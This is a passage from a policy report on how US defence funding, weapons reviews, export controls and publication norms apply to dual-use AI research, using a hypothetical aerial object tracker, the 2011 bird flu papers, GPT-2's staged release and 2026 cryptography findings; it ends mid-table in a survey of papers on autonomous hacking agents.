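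Tucker's factors can apply earlier, but they would flag so much AI research that a funder could not act on every warning. Software that is fast, cheap and widely available is almost by definition easy to misuse and hard to control. The factors would be more useful for comparing versions of one project. For example, the second team could publish its findings but keep the model on its own computers, where it could limit who used it and how many compounds they scored. The third could give maintainers a few months with the flaw finder before releasing it to everyone.

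The July policy requires scientists to reassess their work as it proceeds and to tell the funder when its aims, staff or institutions change. This procedure would transfer well to AI. A DoD funder could require the same of an AI team that adds military images to its training data, connects its software to a weapon, or starts producing working attacks instead of bug reports. These events are easy to recognise, and an official would not have to predict everything that a general method might do.

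## Which reviews apply between the grant and the weapon

Almost none of the tests for dual-use status covered the hypothetical object tracker, so it is a good example for showing what other checks exist. Suppose AFOSR, the Air Force's basic research office, gives the university team a 6.1 grant of $200,000 a year for three years to study how software can follow moving objects seen from the air. The team publishes its method. An Air Force laboratory adapts it to infrared cameras, a test crew flies it on an unarmed drone, and a company builds it into a weapon. The table lists the main checks in order.

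| Stage | Main check | Who does it | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Award (6.1) | Scientific merit and value to defence | AFOSR | A weak or irrelevant proposal |
| University research (6.1) | Ethics review, if the team studies identifiable people | The university | Harm to the people in the study |
| Infrared version and drone flights (6.2, 6.3) | Flight safety | The test range | A dangerous flight |
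| Start of formal development (usually 6.5) | Senior review, for some autonomous weapons | Three senior DoD officials | The weapon programme |
| Purchase and fielding | Legal review, plus a further senior review for some autonomous weapons | Military lawyers and three senior officials | Purchase or use of the weapon |
| Later upgrades (6.7) | New reviews, if the change is large enough | The same lawyers and officials | The upgrade |

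### Before there is a weapon

A likely military use counts in the proposal's favour at the award stage. The July 2026 life-science policy does not apply, and any audit of the team's foreign ties covers who takes part, not what the software might do.

The university's ethics board comes closest to asking about harm. If the team films volunteers for its training videos, the board can insist on their consent and on safe storage of the footage. But the federal rules on research with human subjects, which DoD has adopted, exclude "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research" from the risks a board should consider. The board should therefore not weigh the danger to someone whom a missile might follow ten years later using the team's research.

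During the infrared work and the drone flights, the range staff check that the aircraft will not crash into anyone. The drone carries no weapon, so DoD's rules on autonomous weapons do not apply to it. The laboratory may know which weapons programme wants the tracker, but it does not need anyone to judge whether the tracker should go into a weapon.

### Weapons reviews and the meaning of "study"

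A weapons review is a legal check on whether a new weapon, or its normal use, would break the law of war. Its main basis in treaty law is Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions that more than 170 states have joined. Each member must determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon, means or method of warfare in some or all circumstances. This duty applies during "study, development, acquisition or adoption". Lawyers check whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes needless suffering, and whether soldiers can aim it at a military target. They judge the weapon by its normal use, so a rifle passes even though someone could fire it at civilians.

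The protocol does not define "study". In its 2006 guide to these reviews, the International Committee of the Red Cross took the article to cover the early research phase, when a weapon is still a concept. Governments that carry out reviews mostly tie them to decisions about buying weapons. Britain, for example, links them to the main decision points of a procurement programme. Few governments publish their reviews, so it is hard to know how often lawyers review work before that stage.

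Even on the Red Cross's broad reading, Article 36 concerns a new weapon, and AFOSR's grant does not involve one. The word "study" matters more at the next stages. A laboratory that tests the tracker on images from a missile's camera is arguably studying a weapon, and a government that applied the broad reading would bring in a lawyer at that point.

The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it, so Article 36 does not bind it. The Department of Defense has required legal reviews under its own policy since 1974, three years before states adopted the protocol. Its *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, sets the current rules for weapons with autonomous functions. The directive requires the armed services to review the "intended acquisition, procurement, or modification" of such weapons, but does not list their study.

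A weapons review would probably not stop a missile that uses the tracker. The lawyers who carry out the review worry about weapons that nobody can aim properly, and good tracking makes a missile easier to aim. They could object if the tracker often switched from a military lorry to a passing bus, but they would need test results from realistic conditions to know that it did. The review also does not decide whether a particular attack is lawful. The dispute at Barisha was over one vehicle and the people in it, and no review of the weapon could have settled that in advance.

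### Directive 3000.09

DoD does not ban autonomous weapons or require a "human in the loop". *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explained this before DoD revised its directive in 2023, and the revision kept that approach. Designers must let people apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to a weapon's attacks, but DoD has not clearly defined that phrase. A DoD official told NOTUS, for *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". That is hard to reconcile with the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon system as one that needs no further input from an operator after activation.

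Before formal development of such a weapon, three officials must approve it: the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They check that the design leaves room for human judgement and accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets. The weapon must also stop, or get further instructions from its operator, if it cannot finish an attack within the intended time and area. Plans for testing must be in place, and lawyers must have completed a preliminary review.

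Before the weapon is fielded, the three officials decide again, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the research under secretary. They need test results from realistic conditions, evidence that engineers can quickly reprogram the weapon if it does not work as intended, and a completed legal review. If they refuse approval at either stage, the programme stops.

For a major programme, formal development begins at "Milestone B", the decision to start the detailed engineering funded under 6.5. For a smaller programme, it begins after a preliminary design review. A company could therefore build and fire an autonomous prototype during the 6.3 and 6.4 stages before the three officials consider it, although the directive's general rules on design and testing would already apply.

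Many weapons never need senior approval. The most important exemption covers semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. An operator may select a particular formation of tanks, but "any tank of this model" is too general to count as a selection. The other exemptions cover some defensive weapons under human supervision and some weapons that use non-lethal means, such as jamming, against equipment. The table applies these rules to products that could use much the same tracking code.

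| Product | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Scouting drone that passes positions to artillery | No | The directive excludes unarmed platforms |
| Missile that follows a lorry chosen by its operator | No | It is semi-autonomous |
| Gun that shoots down drones in a mass attack on a staffed base while an operator supervises | No | It defends a base against equipment, not people |
| Jammer that picks out and disables enemy drones | No | It uses non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment |
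| Drone that searches an area and attacks any tank of a given model | Yes | The software selects the target |

A software change that let the missile in the second row choose which lorry to hit could make it an autonomous weapon. The directive requires senior approval for a weapon with both modes, and for an approved weapon whose algorithms, targets or surroundings have changed so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it. But somebody has to recognise that the change is that large. A working group of officials can advise on whether a weapon needs review, but only when a service or agency asks. The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need", and the directive sets no time limit on such a waiver.

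Without a count of approvals, refusals and waivers, nobody outside DoD can tell how strict the review is or how often it has stopped a weapon. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that a DoD spokesperson said the department could not comment on the process for any particular system.

Legal review is the main remaining check on exempt weapons, and DoD is speeding it up for weapons that stop drones. According to a DoD release, reprinted in The St Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, lawyers generally have ten days to complete the review once they have the necessary information. Officials must treat delay as an operational risk, and anyone who denies a request to use such a weapon must record the reasons and send them to a central task force.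 Hegseth later issued a corrected copy of the guidance (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

Ten days may be enough to review a familiar gun with a new sight. For a weapon that relies on the tracker, much depends on what lawyers can demand as "necessary information", because the ten days start only when they have it. The same policy lets services reuse earlier safety reviews unless a material change creates a new risk. That saves time on identical equipment, but retraining the software might seem immaterial and still change what the weapon shoots at.

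### An update that has not appeared

On 5 June 2026 President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026) ordered DoD to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by about 3 September, and to review it every year after that. DoD does not seem to have published an update by early December, so the 2023 directive is still the latest public version. DoD may have finished an update privately, and some of the new policy could stay secret because the memorandum also provides for a classified annex.

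Trump did not specify which rules to change. He wanted AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" and that respects the chain of command. Those aims are compatible with the present review. He also told agencies to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and accused earlier administrations of "undue bureaucracy". An official could cite the memorandum to justify either keeping the senior review or cutting it back.

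In a letter to DoD, Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, asked how the new version would prevent autonomous weapons from firing on American troops and whether 90 days allowed enough analysis (Gallego, 2026). Michael Horowitz, who led the 2023 revision, told NOTUS that he was less concerned because he expects the armed forces to want weapons that work reliably. That is a good reason to expect them to test whether a weapon hits what its operators intend, but it is less reassuring about whom they choose to target.

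Others wanted clearer definitions. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argued for updating the existing ones. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* goes further and proposes treating the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right. This would matter a great deal for Maven and similar systems, because the directive covers only weapon systems. It could also bring the tracker under review when engineers connect it to targeting software, which may happen long before anyone fits it to a missile.

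NSPM-11 also cancelled President Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI in national security and its associated guidance, which had prohibited agencies from using AI to remove human control over decisions to launch nuclear weapons. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill, finished on 10 June, would restore a ban by law, make the directive's review process a legal requirement and create a repository for failures and near misses, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

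A law would be harder to undo than a directive, which DoD can reissue by itself. But under the draft, DoD's operational testing office would check these weapons, and the administration proposes to cut that office's budget by two thirds. If Congress accepts both, the office will have more work and far fewer people to do it.

### The five principles of 2020

In February 2020 the defence secretary adopted five ethical principles, under which DoD's use of AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Staff should use judgement and remain responsible for AI systems, take steps to reduce unintended bias, and understand the technology well enough to audit its data and methods. Each system should have defined uses, and DoD should test it within them. People should be able to switch a system off if it behaves in unintended ways.

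The principles are still formally in force. Directive 3000.09 requires AI in weapons to be consistent with them, and the senior officials must check this at both approvals. For other military AI, DoD relies largely on six "Responsible AI" tenets that it circulated in a 2021 memo. In KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), Alissa Czyz, who led GAO's review of the tenets, said that a memo is "not a department instruction".

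GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) counted 378 uses of AI across DoD. The auditors surveyed officials on ten projects, including automatic target recognition. Most had taken at least first steps to follow the tenets, but four said their project's requirements did not match the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment. Ten projects are a small sample, and some were at an early stage.

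The staffing figures are stronger evidence of neglect. The division that promotes the tenets had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, and 29 of the 64 tasks in DoD's plan were unfinished in April, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). The working council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. DoD agreed with GAO's recommendations but had not carried them out by 22 October.

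In a January speech, Hegseth said that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". The principles are still a requirement for weapons, but DoD has let much of the work of applying them lapse. They hardly affect the tracking grant, because they govern DoD's own staff and systems, which do not include the professors.

### The UN decision of November 2026

On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine. Its operators had directed it towards the station, and software then appears to have picked out a particular object there, probably propane tanks. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* reports that investigators found a commercial Nvidia computer and what seemed to be visual recognition software in the wreckage. Under the American definition, whether the drone was an autonomous weapon depends on whether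 its operators intended to hit the station or the tanks.

Governments have discussed lethal autonomous weapons for 13 years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty whose members decide by consensus. The Congressional Research Service notes that the talks had no agreed definition of these weapons. In September 2026, states agreed on the basic elements of one. According to UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI*, a Ukrainian summary of a Washington Post report, the United States and Russia had several safeguards removed from the draft in the same round, including a requirement that a person verify any AI-identified target before a strike. The words "predictably" and "reliably" were also removed.

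On 21 November the treaty's members agreed to start developing international rules. The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) that experts have two years to write a text, and that governments have not decided whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. Since any member can block a consensus, a strict text looks unlikely.

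The decision still matters, because it replaces open-ended discussion with drafting and a deadline. It will do little about research, because the talks concern weapons and the tracker in the university laboratory is not a weapon. But a verification rule could influence what funders ask for, since a weapon that must show its target to a person needs software that can present the evidence clearly.

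### The missing middle

A biologist who wants to make a dangerous microbe more transmissible faces a review before the first experiment, while a company that has designed an autonomous tank hunter faces one before full engineering begins. Most of the tracker's history falls between those two stages, when no DoD rule requires anyone to decide whether the tracker should go into a weapon.

Supporters of this arrangement can point out that a lawyer cannot judge a weapon that does not yet exist. Project Hindsight also found that scientists seldom knew all the uses of their work. An early reviewer would be guessing, and even a good reviewer's predictions of rare events are mostly wrong.

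Suppose that DoD funds 1,000 AI grants and that 20 of them will lead to a weapon that reviewers would want to stop. Reviewers correctly flag 80% of those 20 and wrongly flag 20% of the others. They would flag

(0.8 × 20) + (0.2 × 980) = 16 + 196 = 212 projects,

and fewer than 8% of those would deserve it. Now suppose that they wait until a military laboratory adapts the results, and that 100 projects, including all 20 troubling ones, get that far. With the same accuracy they would flag

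(0.8 × 20) + (0.2 × 80) = 16 + 16 = 32 projects,

half of them correctly. They would probably also be more accurate by then, because they could ask the laboratory what it was building. The price of waiting is that the university team has already published its method. Reviewers could stop DoD's project at that stage, but not a similar one in another country.

This is a good argument against reviewing every basic research grant for distant uses, but a much weaker one against any review before formal development. Uses are often clear by the time applied research begins, and sometimes earlier, as with DARPA's Mind's Eye camera. How serious the delay is also depends on the kind of review. A team could lose its best students during a three-month wait for permission, but a one-page notice that the tracker now works with a missile's camera would take an afternoon to write.

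### Testing behaviour and setting conditions

In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, a 2025 paper at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, Simmons-Edler and colleagues propose regulating weapons by how their AI behaves. They focus on weapons that use modern AI for targeting or battlefield decisions, and argue that existing rules do not distinguish these from older autonomous weapons. They are concerned about unexpected escalation, poor reliability in unfamiliar surroundings and the erosion of human oversight. They want AI researchers to take part at every stage of making and applying the rules.

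Regulation by behaviour would suit the middle stages because engineers can measure behaviour before there is a finished weapon. The Air Force laboratory could test whether the tracker jumps to another vehicle in smoke, or reports high confidence in scenes unlike its training videos. Each later programme could receive those results with the software, so the senior officials would have evidence to start from. Directive 3000.09 already requires robustness tests for AI in weapons, and much of this proposal is to do such tests sooner and with better-qualified people.

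Good test results do not answer objections to who will use the weapon, though. A tracker that never loses its target would pass its tests, and would be more useful to an army that attacks the wrong people.

Funders could act earlier by writing conditions into grants. A duty to report changes in a project, like the one in the life-science policy, could apply to both the university team and any military laboratory that takes over the work. A civilian funder or a university could also keep a veto over use in weapons. A veto could work for software that its owner licenses to named users, but not for a method that anyone can rebuild from a paper. The government's free licence to inventions made with federal money also weakens a veto. DoD is unlikely to veto weapons that it wants.

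American policy is moving against letting outsiders restrict military use of AI. In NSPM-11, Trump told national security agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable AI the armed forces depend on or prevent its use. A law firm writing on Mondaq interprets the memorandum as an order to end contracts with AI companies that wish to limit how the government uses their products. The text is less explicit, referring to companies with a repeated "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the policy. The memorandum is aimed at suppliers, not at professors with grants. But if the tracking team started a company and sold DoD its software on condition that it not be used in missiles, the company would probably have to drop the condition or lose DoD as a customer.

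## What may be published, and who may take part

The university team has already published its object-tracking method by the time an Air Force laboratory adapts the tracker for a weapon. American policy has favoured open publication since the Cold War, and the restrictions that exist depend mostly on who might receive the knowledge. Scientists, journals and AI companies usually decide whether to withhold a result because it is dangerous.

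### The rule of 1985

In the early 1980s, American officials feared that open American science was helping the Soviet Union build better weapons. DoD and NSF sponsored a study chaired by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University. The panel concluded in 1982 that a great deal of technology had reached the Soviet Union but that universities and open publication had contributed little. At a 2025 workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025), Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University said the panel thought that demonstrating achievements openly protected the country better than secrecy.

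President Reagan made this the basis of National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189). The White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985) defines fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share, as distinct from proprietary research and from industrial development, design and production. Under this policy, the products of fundamental research should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control, the agency must classify the work, and it should decide whether to do so before making the award.

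Classification is a deliberately clumsy way to restrict publication. If an official objects to one paragraph of a professor's paper, the agency has to declare the information secret rather than simply ask for the paragraph's removal. Only people with security clearances may then handle the information, and most university laboratories have few people who have them.

The directive has one exception, for restrictions "provided in applicable U.S. Statutes". The new policy relieved academics, but *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article of the time, warned that the directive and its cover memorandum left a loophole. Congress has since passed several laws that limit whom federally funded scientists may work with. NSDD-189 is still in force, and DoD quotes its definition in the 2026 guidance to officials on applying those laws.

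### How work loses its protection

Export controls on items that trade law classes as dual-use follow the 1985 directive. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* exempts technology and software from fundamental research if the researchers intend to publish them and are free to do so. A sponsor may read a draft to remove its own confidential information, or to protect a patent if the delay is temporary. If the sponsor can forbid publication, the work loses the exemption until that power ends.

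The exemption matters most for foreign students and staff. American law treats showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen in the United States as an export, so without the exemption a professor might need a licence to discuss some results with a foreign doctoral student.

However, it covers the results of the research but not everything that goes into it. Suppose a company lends the tracking team the controlled design of its infrared sensor. A Chinese student on the team could help write the paper but would still need a licence to see the design.

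Unlike the 1985 directive, the export rule treats research as fundamental only if the researchers have not accepted restrictions on it for proprietary or national security reasons. This definition is partly circular, because research stays unrestricted as long as nobody has restricted it. The same tracking algorithm could be fundamental research under one contract and subject to export rules under another, so the label is no guide to what the algorithm can do.

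Universities lose the exemption more often because of the contracts they sign than because they invent something dangerous. Berkeley Lab, a federal laboratory in California, tells its staff that they cannot rely on the exemption if a sponsor must approve publication or if they have agreed to restrict the team by citizenship. The regulation is slightly less strict for government-funded projects, which qualify again once the team has satisfied all the government's controls and may publish freely.

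DoD's standard contract clause forbids contractors to release unclassified information without written approval, but it exempts projects that DoD has determined in writing to be fundamental research. Under a 2010 policy memo, officials should leave basic (6.1) research, and applied (6.2) research on university campuses, unrestricted except in rare cases. The National Academies' *Confucius Institutes at U.S. Institutions of Higher Education* (2023) notes that DoD has created contract mechanisms to ensure that it does not treat projects as fundamental research if they use controlled unclassified information, which is not secret but which the government still protects.

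DoD also puts distribution statements on technical documents. Statement A allows public release, statement D limits a document to DoD and its contractors, and statement E limits it to DoD. The tracking team's papers would carry statement A or no statement, while the Air Force laboratory's report on the infrared version would probably carry a more restrictive one. Access would therefore narrow when the laboratory adapts the method, after the original is already public.

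### Checks on partners in 2026

On 8 January 2026 Emil Michael, DoD's under secretary for research and engineering, signed a memo on the security of fundamental research. Edwards (2026), in *Emil Michael Announces Key Actions to Safeguard DOW-Funded Research*, quotes him as wanting to "preserve the research and technological superiority of the U.S. military". AIP's science policy newsletter *The Week of Jan 12, 2026* (2026) reports that the memo bars funding for companies on DoD's list of Chinese military companies and for entities with a documented history of stealing intellectual property. Each year DoD must check every fundamental research award that already carries security conditions and at least 25% of the rest.

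The memo followed an investigation by the House Select Committee on the CCP, which counted about 1,400 papers from June 2023 to June 2025 that involved Chinese partners. Just over half of the papers were tied to China's defence research and industry. The count is evidence of extensive contact with institutions DoD has reason to distrust, but it doesn't measure what they gained, since anyone in Beijing could read the papers after publication.

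DoD reviewers use a table to sort the people in a proposal by risk. The version in Department of War (2026) has four factors: foreign talent recruitment programmes, foreign funding, patents filed abroad, and ties to entities on any of 13 government lists. An active research partnership with a listed entity rules out the award. If someone in the proposal recently wrote a paper with a person at such an entity, officials should require measures to reduce the risk but should not reject the proposal for that alone.

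All four factors concern people and institutions, so a team with no foreign ties could propose software that finds individuals in aerial video and easily pass this review. A chemist studying rust might need a risk plan because of a paper co-written three years ago with a colleague in Shanghai.

In July DoD updated its main list of foreign institutions, called the Section 1286 list after the part of the 2019 defence act that created it. The Week's *Pentagon wants colleges to examine their ties to foreign institutions* reports that the list now has 130 entries, 88 in mainland China and the rest in Russia and Iran. The University of Illinois told its researchers that DoD had added more than 25 institutions, including the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The Standard's *US blacklists Fudan Shanghai Jiao Tong universities over national security fears* described two of the others as prestigious civilian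 universities.

Congress has forbidden DoD to fund fundamental research carried out in collaboration with any institution on the list or with its employees. DoD can waive the ban for a particular grant if that serves national security (Mondaq, 2026). Congress has rejected some tougher proposals. The final defence act left out an amendment that would have made universities track some DoD-funded researchers after they left and report any later work with listed foreign entities (Mondaq, 2026).

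#### Thirty audits

On 17 August DoD gave 30 universities, among them Harvard, MIT and Johns Hopkins, two weeks to audit their ties to listed institutions. It also told them to look for successors to Confucius Institutes, the Chinese government's language and culture centres. According to a Department of War release, the universities had to assess the exposure of sensitive research and end "problematic partnerships" to remain eligible for federal research money.

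DoD announced on 19 October that all 30 had "fully mitigated" the relationships, taking more than 80 "termination-related actions" between them. Some of these actions involved institutions not on the list. DoD praised seven universities for going "above and beyond". Harper (2026), in *Pentagon threatens universities that have ties to 'foreign entities of concern'*, reported no sign that any of the 30 would lose funding, though Michael suggested that more audits might follow.

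The Washington Post analysed 17 of the universities' letters, and its findings, summarised in Custer (2026), *DOD Declares Foreign Partnerships Audit a Success*, make the audits look less dramatic. In many cases the university had already planned to end the programme or the work did not involve sensitive technology, and six universities intended to keep at least some ties to Chinese institutions. DoD could still call those ties "mitigated" if the universities had added safeguards or if the remaining partners were not listed. Defence Secretary Hegseth's description of the 80 programmes as "propaganda cells" set up to steal intellectual property is hard to reconcile with the letters.

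Sarah Spreitzer of the American Council on Education, which represents university presidents, said that DoD had implied wrongdoing without evidence. Hollingsworth's *Pentagon pushes ‘zero tolerance’ audit on foreign university partnerships* (2026) reported her point that the council had helped to create the original list and that most of its members had since moved away from research partnerships with the institutions on it. She also worried that DoD would hold universities responsible for ties older than the list. Other experts objected to the policy itself. Times Higher Education's *Threat to US-China partnerships ‘damaging for both’* (2026) reported their view that a "steady erosion" of research ties harms both the US and China, and MOFCOM, China's commerce ministry, accused Washington of stretching the idea of national security too far.

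Britain has taken a similar but narrower approach. In September it ordered universities to stop working with the China General Technology Research Institute, which its security services believe is a front for espionage, according to Military Times' *Academic institutions sever foreign research ties to comply with Pentagon order* (2026). China denies this.

These measures can't keep a published method from a rival, but they can limit contact before and around the time of publication. That may help, because much of the research that Project Hindsight traced had spread through personal contact. However, American groups also lose access to what their Chinese colleagues know, in a field where China is a leading producer of research.

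### Keeping results from rivals and preventing harm

An official protecting a military lead worries about a rival getting a research result too soon, while someone trying to prevent harm considers what anyone, including the funder, could do with it.

DoD and its critics can agree on restricting a few results, such as a recipe for a dangerous virus, which should not reach a hostile government or a lone attacker. They differ on the object tracker, because DoD keeps the infrared version from China to have better weapons than China does. A critic who fears another strike like the one at Barisha gains nothing from that secrecy, and may lose the chance to test how often the tracker jumps to the wrong vehicle. Publishing a chatbot's weaknesses raises the opposite problem, since an open paper helps criminals in every country, including countries that are not on any restricted list.

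NSDD-189 leaves US agencies few ways to restrict publication. An agency can classify a result or attach conditions to its funding, as the July 2026 life-science policy does. If the research is neither classified nor restricted by contract, the scientists and their journal decide what to publish.

### The bird flu papers

That arrangement faced a serious test in 2011, when two laboratories, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin and Tokyo, made a dangerous bird flu virus spread between ferrets and sent their papers to *Science* and *Nature*. NIH, a civilian agency, funded the work. In December the US government's biosecurity advisers recommended that the journals publish the general findings but leave out the mutations and methods that would let someone repeat the experiments.

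The plan required a way to give the missing details to health officials and vaccine researchers in many countries, but governments never built one. American export law made sharing them harder, because details withheld from publication can lose the exemption for fundamental research and may then need licences. In January 2012 the scientists announced a 60-day pause in this type of work, which lasted about a year. A World Health Organization meeting in February favoured publishing in full after a delay. After reading revised manuscripts in March, the American advisers unanimously backed Kawaoka's paper and voted 12 to 6 for Fouchier's. Both papers appeared within three months.

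The Dutch government, by contrast, told Fouchier that he needed an export licence to send the manuscript to *Science*. He applied under protest and received the licence in April. A Dutch court upheld the requirement in 2013, partly because the work had a practical aim and so was not "basic scientific research", which European rules exempt. An appeal court set the ruling aside in 2015 on procedural grounds. The American exemption includes applied research that scientists intend to publish, so it would have covered such a paper.

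Nobody has shown that the published mutations helped an attacker, but fourteen years without an attack is weak evidence about a rare event. Gronvall thinks restrictions also do harm. At the 2025 workshop, she said that gaps in knowledge about the H5N1 virus now spreading in birds and cows exist partly because research on it has been so difficult. Her criticism applies more to limits on experiments than to the editing of papers, but both discourage scientists from entering the field.

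Journals still have no settled procedure. Valda Vinson of *Science* told the workshop that editors usually expect authors to share data and code, but make exceptions for privacy, biosecurity and sometimes commercial secrets. They decide biosecurity cases one at a time, with outside experts, and she said they "don't really have a good general solution."

The problem is harder in computational biology because the paper may be less useful than the code, trained models and data that authors also release, often before a journal has seen anything. Sara Del Valle of Los Alamos National Laboratory pointed out that most journals require authors to release code, even for epidemic simulations that someone could use to find out where an intervention would fail. Lynda Stuart, who co-chaired a National Academies study of AI in biology, discussed releasing a model but withholding some of its data. She thought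 this would make the model less useful for designing treatments and would not stop a determined attacker, who could retrain it on other data. She preferred rules agreed in advance, such as expert review before publication for any model that can accurately design a new pathogen.

### When publishing helps attackers more

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe tried to explain why the right decision about whether to publish differs between fields. AI researchers had borrowed the habits of computer security, where publishing a flaw often leads to its repair. Shevlane and Dafoe argued that AI researchers cannot assume the same will happen in their field, and listed factors that determine whether disclosure helps attackers or defenders more.

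The effect of publication depends on whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway and whether they have the skill and resources to use it. It also depends on whether publication draws more people into looking for a defence, whether a good one exists, and how hard it is to put in place everywhere. In the earlier patching calculation, p belongs to the first of these factors and r to the last.

The table applies the factors to a flaw in a widely used program, the 2011 bird flu mutations and the invented tracker.

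| Factor | Software flaw | Bird flu mutations | Object tracker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would attackers get it anyway? | Often, because they can search the same program | Only with a skilled virology team | Very likely, because similar methods are public |
| Could they use it? | Quickly | Only with a good laboratory | Yes, with a cheap drone |
| Would more people work on defence? | Yes, starting with the maintainers | Yes, in surveillance and vaccine research | Some, mostly in armed forces |
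| Is there a good defence? | Usually a patch | Partly | Partly, through jamming and camouflage |
| Can the defence spread? | Cheaply, though many owners delay | Slowly | To some soldiers, hardly at all to civilians |

The tracker does badly on the last two rows, and the main argument for publishing it comes from the first row. If similar methods are already public, withholding this one changes little. That argument is much weaker for a method that is the first to make a real advance, as R-CNN was in 2013. It is also easy to abuse, since every group can justify publishing by pointing to the others.

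The framework works only if people agree on who the attacker is. That is easy when the attacker is a computer criminal or a bioterrorist. With a military tracker, the people DoD calls defenders may be the ones firing, and a researcher can't decide which side to help by counting factors. Shevlane and Dafoe considered only misuse, so the ordinary benefits of open science, such as letting others find mistakes, have to be added separately. DARPA used similar reasoning about attackers and defenders when it required the AI Cyber Challenge teams to publish their systems.

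### Releasing models in stages

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that continued a piece of text in plausible prose. It released only a small version at first, for fear that people would use the full one for spam, impersonation and fake news. Larger versions followed in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November. Between releases, outside researchers tested how convincing the text was and how well software could detect it.

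OpenAI said in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Either the danger was smaller than it had feared or the delay had worked, and the record is not enough to tell which. The delay could not have lasted much longer, because in August two recent master's graduates had released a copy of similar size, trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing.

Few leading companies now publish their best models at any stage. Most keep the weights on their own computers and sell access, which lets them refuse requests, watch for abuse and close a customer's account. When they stage a release, they now start by giving access to selected users, as with Claude Mythos Preview.

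Letting people use a model only through the company that built it has one advantage over GPT-2's staged release, which is that the company can withdraw access, while nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded. This protection lasts only until someone else releases a comparable model. Secrecy also moves the decision about what to publish from a scientific community, with journals and reviewers, to one firm that earns money from the product.

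### The lattice cryptography papers

Anthropic's decision in November 2026 was different because it concerned the release of mathematical results. Lattice cryptography protects messages using problems about regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Governments are moving to it because they expect large quantum computers to break older methods. On 30 November Anthropic published four papers of results found by an internal version of its Claude model. According to The Record's *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026), three of the papers support the security of some lattice systems and one describes a new attack. A proof-checking program has verified the proofs.

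The attack is a quantum algorithm for certain lattice problems with extra structure. It runs in quasi-polynomial time, so its running time grows much more slowly with the size of the problem than that of an exponential attack, but still faster than any fixed power of the size. Such a result could have alarmed banks and governments that had just begun to change their systems.

A panel of cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, therefore published its own *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* in the same month. The panel found that the attack does not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA, the American standards, but expected the attack to improve and advised everyone to keep moving to the new methods. On 3 December NIST, the US standards agency, said that it remained confident in its standards.

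Shevlane and Dafoe's factors strongly favoured publishing. An attacker would need a quantum computer able to run the algorithm, while defenders can start work now on stronger versions of the encryption. Early warning is very valuable because replacing encryption takes years. Other groups with powerful models might also have found the attack and kept it secret.

A second discovery in the same week was not published. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reported that British officials had confirmed that these findings, which concern cryptography now in use, were separate from Anthropic's work. The findings had led American officials to urge a faster switch, though they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Withholding the details may well be right if the affected systems are still running, but companies have to take the warning on trust, whereas anyone with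 the training can check Anthropic's proofs.

### What researchers report in practice

Few AI results are reviewed by a panel of experts. In *Recognition Without Mitigation*, Happe and Cito studied how ordinary researchers handle a plainly dangerous subject, AI agents that break into computer systems by themselves. Companies pay for such attacks on their own networks to find weaknesses, a practice called penetration testing, but anyone who obtains the agent can use it to attack someone else's network.

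In June 2026, the researchers searched a publication database and followed citations of two early papers, one of them their own. This gave them 54 papers from 2023 to 2026 that presented a working agent. They scored each paper on 11 points, such as whether it mentioned dual use in the research-ethics sense and whether it offered advice to defenders. Two AI models repeated the scoring, and the researchers reviewed every disagreement.

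| What the 54 papers reported | Share |
|---|---|
| A measure to protect the experiment or its immediate target | 91% |
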